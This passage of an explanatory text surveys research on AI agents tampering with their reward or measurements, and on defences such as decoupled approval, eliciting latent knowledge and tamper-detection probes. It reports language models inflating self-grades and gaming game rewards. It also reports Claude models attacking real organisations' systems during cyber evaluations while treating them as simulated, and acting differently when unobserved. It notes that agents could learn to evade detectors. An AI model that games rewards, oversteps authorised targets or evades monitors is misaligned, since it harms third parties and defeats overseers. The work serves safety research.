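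Kumar and colleagues also consider less physical cases, such as a personal assistant that learns from its user's satisfaction and could get better ratings by making the user dependent on addictive games. The user's stated satisfaction corresponds to the number in REALab's blocks. They propose the platform as a "unit test", a basic check that an agent design should pass before anyone uses it where tampering is possible. An agent that leaves the blocks alone could still manipulate a person, because manipulating a person is different from moving blocks.

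### Judging one action and taking another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), a second DeepMind study, used this world to test a training method called *decoupled approval*. A supervisor rates how good an action would be, including its long-term consequences, so the agent can choose the action with the highest approval without having to plan ahead. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out the first and asks the supervisor about the second, and training changes only the probability of the second.

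Suppose an agent picks an apple half the time and pushes a block the other half. The supervisor's true approval is 1 for picking and 0 for pushing, but a push adds 5 to whatever rating arrives in that step.

| Average rating the agent receives | For picking | For pushing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It asks about the action it takes | 1 | 5 |
| It asks about a separately drawn action | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| The same, but a push raises only ratings of pushing | 1 | 2.5 |

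In the first row, training favours pushing. In the second, both ratings rise by 2.5 on average, because half of all steps include a push whatever the agent asks about. Picking still rates 1 point higher, as it should.

The general argument uses the REINFORCE update from the previous section, applied to the action k that the agent asks about. If tampering adds c to the rating, it adds c ∇ log π(k | s) to the update, where s is the current state. Since the agent draws k independently of the action that causes c, the average of this product is the average of c times the average of ∇ log π(k | s). The second average is always zero because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1. Tampering therefore adds noise to the training but doesn't change the average update.

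The proof requires c to be the same for every question, and the last row of the table shows what happens when it isn't. An assistant that persuades its user to love addictive games raises only the ratings of games. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic forms of tampering don't keep c the same across questions, but the theorem about corrupted reward channels shows that some restriction is necessary.

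The method was tested on a task with small apples worth 1 and a large apple worth 10 behind a door. The agent opens the door by standing on a sensor. An episode counted as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward per episode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reward, sent through the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
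| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reward, bypassing the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |

(Policy gradient methods are the family that includes REINFORCE.) The agent in the last row gains nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% is probably accidental. The better of the two decoupled agents has the same rate.

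Most of the improvement came before decoupling, though. Tampering had already fallen from 78% to 18% or 26% when agents used approval instead of reward and chose the best-rated action instead of planning ahead. These agents moved the blocks only if they came across them while collecting apples. Decoupling removed more than half of the remaining tampering.

The experiment was a favourable test in two ways. First, pushing a block shifts the number by the same amount whatever the agent asked, which is the kind of tampering that the proof covers. Second, the supervisor was a neural network that had already learned the task from the true rewards, so it could give the long-term value of every action, which a human supervisor often wouldn't know. The results are averages of only two training runs per agent, and the results for the agent with ordinary reward varied by about 20 percentage points between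 runs.

### Language models that grade themselves

Developers increasingly use language models to judge their own answers during training, which gives a model a much more direct way to change its reward than pushing a block. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) studied what happens when a model's own grade becomes its reward. The target is the quality of an answer, and the channel is the grade between 0 and 1 that the model gives it. The model can break the channel by always giving itself a 1.

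They first state when controlling the channel beats doing the task. A *task action* affects the agent's observation only by changing the world. Other actions can affect the observation directly, and one of these is the wireheading action. They make three assumptions about it, with rewards between 0 and 1:

1. The wireheading action always brings an expected reward of 1.
2. No task action brings an expected reward above some limit r, which is less than 1.
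3. The wireheading action is available in every state.

Let γ be the discount factor, a number from 0 up to but not including 1 that says how much the agent values a reward one step later. An agent that wireheads forever gets

1 + γ + γ² + ... = 1 / (1 − γ)

An agent that does the task once gets at most r in that step. Afterwards it can do no better than the maximum in every step, so its total is at most r + γ / (1 − γ). The difference is

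1 / (1 − γ) − r − γ / (1 − γ) = 1 − r

which is greater than zero. With γ = 0.9 and r = 0.8, wireheading is worth 10 and doing the task once is worth at most 9.8.

The assumptions already contain most of this conclusion. The proof adds that the agent's patience doesn't matter, since γ drops out of the difference. The third assumption also rules out somebody noticing and taking the wireheading action away, which was the main risk for Cohen's agent with its sheet of paper.

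In the self-grading case, an action consists of an answer and a grade. A model that gives its answer a 1 gets the same reward whether it wrote an excellent summary or nonsense. The result shows that a grade of 1 earns more reward than an honest lower grade, and that the reward no longer depends on the answer. It doesn't show that the answers must get worse.

Africa and Ting trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks. The models had to decide whether a film review was positive or negative, solve single-digit arithmetic problems, or summarise a news article in one sentence. For the summaries, "accuracy" meant a ROUGE score, which measures how much the wording overlaps with a reference summary. Each run lasted 500 rounds and used one of three set-ups:

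- *Control:* the model answers, and the reward is the external score.
- *Honest:* the model answers and then grades itself, but the reward is still the external score.
- *Selfgrade:* the model answers and then grades itself, and the grade is the reward.

The last two use the same prompts, so a difference between them should come from whether the grade controls the reward, not from the act of grading.

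On summaries, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade set-up rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05. In the Control set-up, both were about 0.20. Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic even though it inflated its grades, so a model can still do the task after learning to overrate itself.

The researchers define *grade inflation* as the average grade minus the average accuracy. With Selfgrade, it was about 0.92 on summaries and 0.20 on film reviews. When the grades no longer set the reward, inflation was still about 0.55 on summaries, but close to zero or negative on film reviews and arithmetic. Control over the reward therefore accounts for roughly 0.37 of the inflation on summaries.

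Africa and Ting call this remainder overconfidence. Part of it may come from using ROUGE, which gives a low score to a good summary worded differently from the reference, so that a fair grade counts as inflated. The Honest set-up also doesn't train a model to grade accurately, because the reward depends only on the answer.

They suggest that inflation is worse on summaries because the task is more ambiguous. A simpler possibility is that lower accuracy leaves more room for inflation. A grade can't exceed 1, so a model with an accuracy of 0.75 can inflate by at most 0.25, while one with an accuracy of 0.05 can inflate by up to 0.95. Comparing the tasks fairly would require an ambiguous task and a clear one on which the models are equally accurate.

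The experiment doesn't settle the dispute between Cohen and Turner. It used REINFORCE, the method Turner had in mind. REINFORCE makes high grades more common whether or not the model aims for reward or has learned that the grade controls it. The same update makes whatever answer came with a high grade more likely, good or bad, which may be why Llama's summaries were so poor.

The models also didn't have to discover the channel, because the prompt asked them for a grade. Africa and Ting note that larger models might resist inflating their grades or do it more subtly. They warn that a model that understands its situation could inflate its grades even when the grades don't determine its reward, for example to influence whether its developer releases it.

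The 2026 study with the tomato game included some larger models. Çağatan and Zhao trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on four other games from the collection. In the boat race, the agent gets a reward whenever it crosses an arrow in the right direction, so it can collect rewards by stepping back and forth over one arrow. The models with 7 and 14 billion parameters reached an observed reward of about 22 with a hidden score near zero, a gap that did not exist before training. These agents exploited a badly chosen reward but did not control the measurement itself, as the models in the Selfgrade set-up did.

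In a second game, an agent that takes a short cut loses 30 points of observed reward only if a supervisor is present, but it always loses 30 points from its hidden score. After training, the model with 14 billion parameters had an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. The original game has no supervisor in half of its episodes, so one would expect a gap of 15 from a model that takes the short cut whenever the supervisor is absent. Prompts that encouraged exploration delayed this behaviour in a smaller model but didn't prevent it.

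### Evaluations with an open internet connection

The researchers in all these experiments knew how the channel worked, but in a 2026 case neither the developers nor the AI systems did. Anthropic was testing the hacking skills of its Claude language models in exercises where a model has to find secret information on another machine in a fictional network. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), the models were told in the prompt that the environment was a simulation without internet access, although a misconfiguration had left the machines connected to the internet. In six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, Claude models gained unauthorised access to systems belonging to three real organisations.

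The models needed to know whether a machine that responded was real or part of the exercise. The responses couldn't settle this, because a good simulation sends the same data as a real machine. The models had to rely on the assumption that they couldn't reach anything outside the exercise, which was false. The prompt also didn't specify which systems they were allowed to attack.

In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude had believed, at least at first, that the systems it found were part of the simulation, and described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It partly withdrew this on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which added a fourth incident and said that Anthropic should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote. The table therefore shows what the models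 *said* about their surroundings.

| Model | What it took the environment to be | What it did then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that was part of the exercise | Continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A simulation, with brief doubts | Continued |
| Internal research model | A copy of the whole internet, later the real one | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | A target that belonged to the exercise | Continued |

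The models didn't all make the same mistake. Opus 4.7 was right that the company was real but wrong about permission. It assumed the company was part of the exercise because the company was reachable and had the same name as the fictional target. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, when the early Opus 4.6 was questioned later, it described the system as a target made for the exercise in 79% of its answers and as a real machine included in the exercise in the other 21%.

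Mythos 5 is the hardest case to interpret. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly judged the systems to be real in about 1% of its steps. This difference alone doesn't prove that the model reasoned badly, because it had read a prompt saying that there was no internet access and the copies hadn't. An agent that trusts such a prompt should need more evidence before concluding that a system is real.

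But enough evidence should outweigh even a strong prior. Suppose the model starts out 99.9% sure that everything is simulated, and each sign of the real internet is twice as likely if the internet is real. Ten independent signs would then bring the probability of a simulation down to about 50%. Mythos 5 avoided this update by assuming a more elaborate simulation. When outside security scanners reacted to something it had done, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise. If a simulation can explain any reading, no reading counts against it, just as no series of temperatures counted against the inverted thermometer. The prior should reflect the added complexity, since a simulation of much of the internet is far less likely than one of a single company's network.

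It's also unclear how much the false assumption affected what Mythos 5 did. Anthropic reran the model from a point shortly before it committed to a harmful plan, with added evidence that the internet was real. The model then said that the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs. It abandoned the original plan every time only when it was told explicitly that the machine was on the public internet, and in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. It also acknowledged possible real harm more often when it was told that the people running the test wouldn't read its answers (27% of answers, compared with 13% normally).

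Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task, but found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading. Anthropic also inspected the network's internal activity and found weak evidence that some of the model's statements were more confident than its internal state. The research organisation METR has agreed to investigate independently, initially for eight weeks.

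The research model's decision to stop is less reassuring because it continued its attack in most of Anthropic's reruns of parts of that incident. In the company's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions roughly 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly this time, that their environment was a simulation, so the test can't show how they would behave on the real internet.

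## Tying a goal to the cause instead of the reading

An agent that wants "yes" readings from a strawberry detector has a reason to fake them, but one that wants strawberries doesn't, as long as it understands that a faked "yes" isn't a strawberry. Several researchers have therefore tried to design agents whose goals are about what causes their readings. The simplest proposals need only labelled examples, while later ones need a model of the world and a way for people to find the part of it that represents the strawberry.

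### Five conditions for a toy solution

Yudkowsky starts with a teacher who shows an AI various objects through a webcam and tells it which ones are strawberries. The AI could learn a concept about the fruit or one about patterns of pixels, which a picture in front of the webcam would also satisfy. He proposed a small version of the problem as a research project, which would be to build a program that

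1. has a causal model of its environment,
2. can learn concepts at any level of this model, including the raw sense data,
3. can learn a goal concept and pursue it,
4. could fool its own senses or make fake objects, and
5. learns a goal about a cause of the data (a "proximal" cause in his wording, a distal one in the psychologists'), and shows this by pursuing the real thing even when it could fool itself.

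The second and fourth conditions rule out programs that can't have a goal about pixels or can't fool their senses, because such programs would pass the final test without solving the problem. The agents in the tomato-watering game did fool their senses, but they had no causal model, and nobody had tried to teach them a goal about real tomatoes. A program could also pass the test because it hasn't learned that it can fool its senses, so a tester would have to check for that.

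### The finger and the strawberry

Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, an article on a website about AI alignment and mathematics, explains why labelled examples tend to teach the wrong concept. In its example, a person called User1 puts objects on a pedestal in front of the AI's webcam. User2 watches and presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry there. The labels come from a long chain:

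strawberry farm → strawberry → User1 puts it on the pedestal → User2 sees it → User2 judges that it's a strawberry → User2 presses the button

People want the AI to learn about the strawberry, but it receives only the button presses. Suppose User1 shows 1,000 objects, of which 300 are strawberries, and 20 of those come from a garden instead of a farm. User2 presses the button for all 300. She also presses it for ten plastic strawberries that fool her, and twice by accident when she slips on a banana peel while a scarf is on the pedestal. The AI could use any of these concepts to predict the labels:

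| Concept | Labels it predicts wrongly |
| --- | --- |
| Comes from a strawberry farm | 32 |
| Is a strawberry | 12 |
| Makes User2 think it's a strawberry | 2 |
| Makes something press the button | 0 |

The concepts further down the chain do better because the strawberry affects the label only through the later links. A concept about the button already covers strawberries, insofar as they lead to button presses, but a concept about strawberries can't cover banana peels. Careful labelling narrows the gap but doesn't reverse the order, and if User2 never made a mistake, the last three concepts would tie.

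According to function-based accounts of meaning, pressing the button means "strawberry" even when User2's finger slips, because that is what people use the button for. But a learning algorithm that only fits the labels has no access to that purpose.

The AI might run experiments to find out which concept is right. It could make a plastic strawberry that fools User2, or press the button itself while the scarf is on the pedestal. Both times the label would be "yes", which counts against the strawberry concept. Like the sheet of paper in front of Cohen's camera, each experiment breaks the chain at one link and shows that the label follows the later links. Adding a User3 who can overrule User2 only makes the chain longer, because the AI could also fool or bypass User3.

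The problem may not appear in early tests. An AI that doesn't yet understand User2's psychology may find that "strawberry" is the available concept that best predicts the labels. It would behave well until it learned enough to find a better predictor.

One of several responses Arbital lists is a conservative agent, which would achieve its goal in ways as similar as possible to the labelled examples, for instance by buying the same brand of strawberries from the same supermarket. This excludes many tricks, but also new methods, which an AI looking for a cure for cancer would need. The approach also requires a good measure of similarity. If the agent compared pixels, a photograph of one of the training strawberries might count as more similar to the examples than a real strawberry seen from an unusual angle.

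The AI could instead describe the competing concepts and ask people which one they meant, which avoids the misleading experiment. But people would have to understand the descriptions, and the AI would have to describe the concepts honestly.

Another option is to make the learning algorithm look for a simple relation between the object and the label, and forbid it from using User2's psychology or the button. The AI might still use the forbidden information indirectly, by adding increasingly complicated properties to its "strawberry" concept until they amounted to a description of whatever fools User2. Designers could limit the concept's complexity once the AI has learned it well enough, or check whether it includes facts about User2. In the example, they would have to prefer a concept that gets 12 labels wrong to one that gets none wrong, without knowing which 12 labels are mistakes. Arbital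 calls this approach difficult but not obviously impossible. Unlike conservatism, it addresses the cause of the problem, but it works only if people can tell which part of the AI's model represents the strawberry and which part represents User2.

### Computing the goal from a model of the world

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) wanted to stop agents from using Ring and Orseau's delusion box, which lets an agent choose its own observations. He noticed that people can often resist such temptations. When his dogs are out of sight, he still cares whether they're happy, and he judges this from his beliefs about them, not from what he currently sees. A film on television changes what he observes, but it only affects his ideas about an invented world.

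His agent therefore works in two steps. First it finds the model q that best explains its history h of actions and observations:

q = the program that maximises P(h | q) × ρ(q)

Here ρ(q) is the prior probability of the program, which is higher for shorter programs. The agent then computes the utility (how good the outcome is) from the model's internal states:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u(h, z)

The sum runs over every sequence of internal states z the model could have gone through. Suppose the utility is 1 if there is a strawberry and 0 if there isn't. The sum is then the probability of a strawberry. With the detector from earlier, it is 0.89 after an ordinary "yes" and 0.02 after an ordinary "no", but it stays at 0.30 after a "yes" that the agent has forced.

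So the agent gains nothing by forcing the reading. Looking at an unforced reading doesn't by itself raise the expected utility either, because a 32% chance of 0.89 and a 68% chance of 0.02 average out to 0.30. The agent would look only to decide whether to fetch a strawberry, and a false reading doesn't help with that decision. This all depends on including the agent's actions in h, because an agent that knew only its observations couldn't tell a forced "yes" from an ordinary one.

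The designers have to specify the utility function before the agent has learned its model. They can program both the model and the utility function in advance for a game like chess, but they can't define such a utility function for a completely unknown environment. For the physical world, which is somewhere in between, Hibbard suggests that the designers could supply specifications such as written descriptions, pictures or sounds, and the agent would look for structures in its model that match them. If it found no match, it would fail or keep searching.

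A match can also be wrong. Strawberry pictures might match the part of the model that represents strawberries, or the part that represents things that look like strawberries on camera. This is the pointing problem again, because a causal chain produced the pictures too. Hibbard supports his proposal with two worked examples but acknowledges that he hasn't proved it for a broad class of agents.

What the utility function means can also change as the agent learns. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that the utility has to depend on the agent's entire history because the model does. One surprising observation can therefore lead the agent to a different model, in which it has to find the strawberry again.

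### What a causal diagram can rule out

Causal influence diagrams show more generally when an agent could benefit from changing its readings. They are causal graphs that also mark the agent's decisions and its goal. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, give the example of a program that recommends how many calories a person should eat to get fit. The right amount depends on how active the person is, but the program sees only the number of steps from a fitness tracker:

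activity → step count → recommendation → fitness

Activity also affects fitness directly. The step count affects fitness only through the program's own recommendation, so the program would benefit from a more accurate step count but not simply from a higher one. If the goal were a high step count instead of fitness, shaking the tracker would help achieve it.

For an agent that receives reward for its readings, Everitt and colleagues (2021) draw a diagram with two paths from the action to the reward:

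action → state of the world → reading → reward
action → channel → reading → reward

The agent can have an instrumental goal to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's actions to its reward. In this diagram, both the world and the channel lie on such a path. Such a diagram can rule out a reason to tamper but can't prove one exists, because an arrow shows only that one thing *may* affect another.

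Their example is the grid where the agent can cover its view with fake diamonds. They first point out that, in principle, a reward function could prevent this by using the full history of actions and observations. It could reward the agent only for moving one step up, then one step to the right, and then stopping, which is the best way to deliver the diamond. But anyone who knows the right moves could program the agent to make them.

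Their second solution, from Hibbard, gives the reward function the agent's *belief state*, a summary of what the agent has learned, instead of the latest picture. An agent that has put four fake diamonds in its view may still believe that the goal area is empty, and a reward function that interprets this belief correctly would give it no reward.

In the grid, the agent has a reason to keep track of the real diamond even when it can no longer see it. Trying to add a fifth fake removes all the fakes, and the agent's model can predict what the agent would see then only if it represents where the diamond is. If the fakes were permanent and nothing else the agent could observe depended on the diamond's position, training the model to predict observations would not require it to represent the diamond.

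The reward function must also match how the model encodes its beliefs. Suppose a model encodes "90% likely that the diamond is here" as (0.9, 0.1), but after more training encodes it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function built for the first version would then reward the agent for the opposite of what the designers wanted. An agent that foresees this might resist the training to protect its current goal. Everitt and colleagues therefore describe an agent that plans as if its model will never change, which gives it no reason to influence the model. This result assumes that the reward function stays fixed and that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

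Even then, the agent can cheat if it can reach a belief state that the reward function misreads. Belief-based rewards still need an accurate channel between the world and the reward, since the agent's model becomes part of that channel. The advantage is that the agent needs accurate beliefs to plan, while it doesn't need the reward function's camera to show an accurate picture if it has its own camera.

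Ward, Everitt and colleagues discuss *path-specific objectives*, which leave out some of an agent's effects. Suppose fetching a strawberry raises the chance of a "yes" from 5% to 95%, while holding up a photograph raises it to 100%. An agent that maximizes the chance of a "yes" will choose the photograph. A path-specific objective could instead count only the effects that go through the strawberry and calculate the rest as if the agent had done nothing. Fetching a strawberry would still score 95%, but holding up the photograph would score 5%.

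The agent would have no reason to tamper, but it would also have no reason to keep the camera working, so it might still block the camera by accident. Their own example is a recommender system that influences its users' moods to get better feedback. Giving the users an AI assistant, or tools for examining the system's internals, may make them harder to fool but doesn't remove the incentive to fool them. A path-specific objective would remove it, but only if the designers have a causal model with a separate variable for the users' preferences. In the camera case, they would need separate variables for the strawberry and the channel.

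### The pointers problem

All the model-based proposals need somebody to find the right variable in the agent's model. John Wentworth calls this the *pointers problem*. People care about variables in their own models of the world, such as whether a strawberry is on the pedestal or whether a friend is happy. They can't observe these directly and may be wrong about them. The agent may predict the same observations with a model that has no corresponding variables, as some of AIXI's programs do.

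In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) give an easy case. A person might think of a diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country, while a model might record what is at every point in space. A program could translate between the two descriptions by searching all the points for the diamond and checking which of the person's descriptions fits its location.

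In a harder case, aliens who are simulating our universe hand us the program that runs the simulation. The program predicts everything we see, but no part of it is labelled "diamond". Christiano and colleagues think people might recognise the right translation between its terms and ours if they found it, and that finding it could be much quicker than discovering the simulation's laws on their own. They don't have a procedure that would reliably find or check the translation for every possible model.

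There may not always be one right translation. An agent that models each molecule in a kitchen still has to decide when a strawberry being crushed becomes jam. Most people have never decided this, so their own models have no variable that determines it either.

The problem might be less severe in practice than in the worst case. A model that predicts videos of ordinary rooms probably has to represent objects somehow, because the same object appears in many frames. But that doesn't show that a more advanced model would divide the world up as people do. An agent could also exploit even a small error in the translation if doing so made its goal easier to reach.

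### The guarded diamond

In a paper published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu approached the problem by asking how people could get an AI to tell them what it has worked out. Their example is a *SmartVault*, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. One part of its AI, the predictor, predicts what the camera will show after a given sequence of actions. Another part searches for actions that lead to videos that people judge good.

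Some of those sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might stop a robber, while another might replace the diamond with a fake or alter the camera picture, and the predicted video could look the same in each case. More cameras would help against simple tricks, but Christiano and colleagues don't want safety to depend on always having more sensors than the AI can fool.

If the predictor correctly predicts that the camera will show a diamond *because* someone will tamper with the camera, its calculation must somehow depend on the tampering. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" calls such information *latent knowledge* and proposes training an additional part, the *reporter*, to use that calculation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

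People can train the reporter on cases they understand and hope that it will also answer correctly on harder ones. But at least two reporters would do equally well in training. The *direct translator* translates what the predictor has inferred about the diamond into human terms. The *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from only the actions and the predicted video.

| What happened | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Training label |
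| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The diamond is safe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber took it, and the camera shows this | No | No | No |
| A robber took it and clumsily taped a photo to the camera | No | No | No |
| A robber took it and tampered with the camera undetectably | No | Yes | None, because people couldn't label it correctly |

The two reporters differ only in the last row, so the training data can't distinguish them. If people had wrongly labelled one case in a hundred, the human simulator would even get a better score, because it would reproduce the mistakes while the direct translator would disagree with those labels. User2's plastic strawberries had the same effect. A reader of *ARC's first technical report*, the forum post about the paper, traces the problem to *partial observability*, which means the observations don't include everything that is going on. Predicting labels from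 observations is then easier than working out which states of the world people intended the labels to reward.

Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to collect better data. In one, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the other people, and then labels the result. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could discover. The operator exploits number 9, while the observers check only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and notice nothing. A reporter that imitates the observers would be wrong. One that imitates an extremely thorough person, who checks all 100, would give the right answer in this case, but it would still miss an attack based on physics that no person understands.

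People could also use AI assistants to learn more physics. Christiano and colleagues reply that ordinary training might find useful knowledge much more efficiently than any assistant could explain it, so the predictor could still know more than people do. If people instead adopted the best predictive model, it might not contain a diamond, and they would face the pointers problem again. Christiano and colleagues also consider ways to make training favour the direct translator when both reporters fit the data, but again find possible counterexamples.

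They reject a method if they can describe any plausible case in which it fails, so they have not shown that ordinary training would usually produce a human simulator. They say it isn't obvious which reporter training would find. But the argument does show that a perfect score on questions people can answer doesn't prove honesty on questions they can't.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal from a later contest to compare pairs of cases. In one pair, the diamond is safe in the first case and stolen in the second, but a hacked camera makes the predicted videos identical. The human simulator has to give the same answer in both cases, while the direct translator can give different answers. Training could therefore reward reporters that respond to what actually happens. But a reporter could also give different answers because of an irrelevant difference between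 the cases, such as when the robber arrived, so somebody would still have to find out which differences matter.

### Checking whether a reading arose in the usual way

Checking whether a reading has its usual cause may be easier than translating the whole model. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the idea with an imaginary robot called Rob, who understands how a predictor works in ordinary cases but knows almost nothing else. Someone shows Rob the calculation behind the prediction that one sensor will report a diamond, and asks him what the other sensors will report. In an ordinary case, he recognises the part of the calculation that represents the diamond and expects the other sensors to report it too. If the first sensor's report is due to tampering, the calculation looks strange to him, and he can't say what the others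 will report.

Nobody knows how to build Rob, and Roger and colleagues aren't certain that the idea is coherent. They mention another clue that is easier to use. A person or an AI that tries to fool several sensors will sometimes fool only some of them. If one camera shows a diamond and another shows an empty pedestal, somebody has probably interfered. A model that has learned to predict these failed attempts might represent them in a way that also helps detect successful tampering.

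The researchers, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, built four datasets to test this. Each example is a text with several yes-or-no measurements and a true answer, which they hid from the detectors during training.

| Dataset | Text | Measurements | True answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diamond in a vault | Short Python program in which a "robber" and a "protector" change a list of objects | Maximum shine, maximum hardness, and whether the printed list contains "Diamond" | Whether the list still contains the diamond |
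| Generated stories | Story in which an AI plans to make a certain profit | What an auditor would learn from the bank's website, a phone call and the transactions | Whether the money is in the account |
| Text properties | Instructions to edit a text if it meets certain conditions | Whether the edited text has the expected properties | Whether the text meets the last condition |
| Function correctness | Computer program with a set of tests | Whether it passes each test | Whether it is correct |

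For the stories, the language model GPT-4 supplied both the auditor's findings and the true answers. In the diamond dataset, a robber might swap the diamond for a rock of the same hardness, while other code makes the vault report the right shine and print the word "Diamond". All three measurements are then positive although the diamond is gone, which Roger and colleagues call a *fake positive*. In a *real positive*, the measurements are positive and the diamond is there.

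Each dataset has a *trusted* part, where the measurements always match the truth, and an *untrusted* part, where they sometimes don't. The trusted part represents situations simple enough for people to understand. In each version of the diamond dataset, the training data contain 5,000 trusted and 20,000 untrusted examples. Of the untrusted examples, 40% are real positives and 10% are fake positives, but the detector has no labels to distinguish them.

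The researchers first trained a language model to predict the measurements from the text. They then trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal numbers as input, to distinguish trusted examples from untrusted ones whose measurements disagree. Finally, they applied the probe to examples where all the measurements are positive, and it marked an example as suspicious if the model's internal numbers resembled those for examples whose measurements disagree. The researchers call this method "probing for evidence of tamper".

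A second probe learned to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted ones, in the hope that fake positives would be easier to tell apart from the trusted ones than real positives would be. A third method trained a probe on the trusted examples after removing from the model's internal numbers the information about whether all measurements were positive. A fourth, exclusion fine-tuning, changed how the model itself learned to combine the measurements.

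The score, called AUROC, is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen real positive above a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. On the diamond dataset, the first probe scored 0.93, the second 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. A simpler version of exclusion fine-tuning scored 0.90, so the researchers doubt that exclusion fine-tuning works for the reason they expected.

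A score of 0.93 still leaves many errors. If the detector's scores for real and fake positives follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that lets through 5% of the fakes also rejects about a third of the real positives. Of the 8,000 real and 2,000 fake positives in the training data, about 5,400 real and 100 fake would remain, reducing the share of fakes from 20% to about 2%. This filtering could still be useful in training an agent, because failing to reward some good actions does less harm than rewarding tampering.

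The researchers also tested whether they could choose such a threshold without knowing the true answers. They assumed the scores came from a mixture of two bell curves and aimed to let through 5% of the fakes. The actual rates were fairly close, at 3.8% for the first probe and 3.5% for the second.

The results for the other datasets were worse. The first probe also did best on the stories, though it was far from perfect, and it beat the simple methods on the text properties. On function correctness, none of the new methods did better than the simplest ones. The paper is inconsistent about how well the methods did on diamonds compared with a probe that had seen the true answers. According to one passage, none came close to it, but according to a summary table, four did.

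The failures on the last two datasets fit the explanation based on partial tampering. A faulty program often passes some tests and fails others without any attempt to deceive, so disagreement between the tests is weak evidence of tampering. The detectors rely on an assumption about how tampering fails that doesn't hold in these two datasets. Some kinds of tampering might also leave no evidence even when they fail.

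The success on diamonds also needs caution, because the programs came from templates the researchers wrote by hand. They also left difficult cases out of the diamond test data where the diamond is safe but at least one measurement would have been positive without it. The models had between 350 million and 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A larger model could answer some of the questions if asked directly. Roger and colleagues chose not to rely on this, because in cases people don't understand, a model might answer with what people would believe, as the human simulator does.

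The tampering in all four datasets was also fixed in advance, and no agent was rewarded for getting past the detector. If developers used such a probe to train an agent, the probe's output would become another reading, which the agent could raise either by leaving the sensors alone or by finding a kind of tampering that the probe doesn't recognise. Roger and colleagues propose testing this with agents that are rewarded for avoiding detection.
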